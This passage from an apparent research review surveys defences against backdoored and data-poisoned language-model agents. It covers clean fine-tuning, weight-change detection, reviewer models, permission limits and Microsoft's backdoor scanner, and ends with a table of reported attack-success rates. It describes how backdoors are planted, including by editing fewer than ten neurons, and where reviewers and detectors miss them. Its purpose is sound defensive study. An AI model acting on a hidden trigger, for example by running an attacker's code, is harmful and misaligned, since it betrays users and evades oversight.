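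Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a user who downloads a poisoned agent can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data. The customer-service backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time, and the web backdoor worked every time. These backdoors were unusually strong, since half of the customer-service data and a quarter of the web data were poisoned. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the fine-tuning did not use the real trigger, so the result is weak evidence about training on safe responses to prompts that contain it.

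Another defence tested, Watch the Weights, compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It identifies the main directions of change and flags any input that affects them unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal inputs came from examples unlike those in the test. More similar examples might reduce the false alarms, but someone with an unfamiliar model may not know which ones to use.

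Another option is to have a second model review each action before the agent carries it out. The table shows how often three OpenAI models flagged malicious actions and how often they flagged harmless ones.

| Reviewing model | Web attacks caught | Web false alarms | Customer-service attacks caught | Customer-service false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
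| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

As a reviewer of the agent's actions, GPT-5 mini was perfect on one set of tasks and useless on the other. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because the reviewer has to know what the user wanted and what the agent has already done. Newer models may be better at this, but using one to review every action would still be expensive.

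Restricting the agent's permissions doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that can't contact unknown servers can't send them data, however it was trained. It might still delete files, change permissions or send private information through an approved email service. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* describes several such Microsoft products, including isolated environments for running agents, which were in early preview.

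### Scanning downloaded models

Microsoft has also worked on detecting backdoors before anyone uses a model. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's researchers had found three practical signs of a poisoned model. According to AI News, the resulting scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%.

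The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models whose backdoor made them write vulnerable code. This could be especially useful for safe-response training, since a defender could pair each reconstructed trigger with secure code and retrain the model. As with other trigger inversion methods, retraining could leave the original backdoor in place if the reconstructed trigger doesn't exactly match the original.

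An attacker who controls the model file doesn't need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent, and reports that advanced AI agents can find the unusual edits. In practice, this means that "model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code", as a TechRadar headline puts it.

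### Advice and evidence

Recommendations to use adversarial training do not show that it stops data poisoning, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are serious enough problems that they can justify the training even if it does nothing about backdoors. SecAlign, for example, stopped ordinary prompt injections but not those that used a planted backdoor, and Anthropic's rapid-response results concerned only jailbreaks of deployed models.

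Souly and colleagues say that supervised safety training "may be effective against backdoor attacks", but the evidence comes from their own test with German answers, where they knew what the backdoor did. For future work, they recommend filtering data before training and looking for backdoors afterwards.

The danger to agents has made the origin of data and models a practical security concern. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Some companies also check models after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did in the experiments of Bowen and colleagues. These checks can find a model that has become harmful in general but could miss one that misbehaves only after a secret trigger.

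A developer could test safe-response training by having one team plant a backdoor in a copy of its model and another team try to remove it without knowing the trigger. The first team would then measure the attack success rate with the real trigger, along with over-refusal and clean accuracy. Repeating the test with triggers based on style, meaning and circumstance would show how much the result depended on the kind of backdoor.

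### Which defences researchers have tested in each situation

The situations in this table overlap, since untrusted data or an untrusted model may contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The results come from different attacks and metrics, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

| Situation | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known trigger | Training on the trigger with correct answers | Attack success of 0.02% or less in the tests of Li and colleagues |
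| Unknown trigger | Retraining on the model's own guesses at the trigger | Attack success of 0% to 5.1% in the tests of Shen and colleagues |
| Unknown trigger | Four defensive triggers (MB-Defense) | Attack success of 3.7% or less on Llama 2 7B, with some loss of accuracy |
| Unknown trigger | Adversarial training on prompts found by searching | Did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* |
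| No trigger | Adding as many refusals as harmful examples | Highly harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0% in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| No trigger | Rewriting the data (OBBR) | Compliance scores of 26% to 35%, against 57% to 76% without rewriting |
| Untrusted data | Rewriting the data (OBBR) | Average backdoor success fell from 74.6% to 30.7% |
| Untrusted data | Filters based on words, meaning or a judge | Caught 2% to 68% of the poison in the tests of Draganov and colleagues |
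| Untrusted data | Guardrail models | Caught 0% to 69.3% of the poison in the tests of Boisvert and colleagues |
| Untrusted model | Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | Attack success of 1.0% to 7.1% on Llama 3.1 8B when the defender guessed the attacker's goal |
| Untrusted model | Merging with a clean model (Lethe) | Attack success of 16% or less on the three main test models |
| Untrusted model | Fine-tuning an agent on clean data | Attack success stayed above 90% |
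| Untrusted model | Microsoft's scanner | Detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors |
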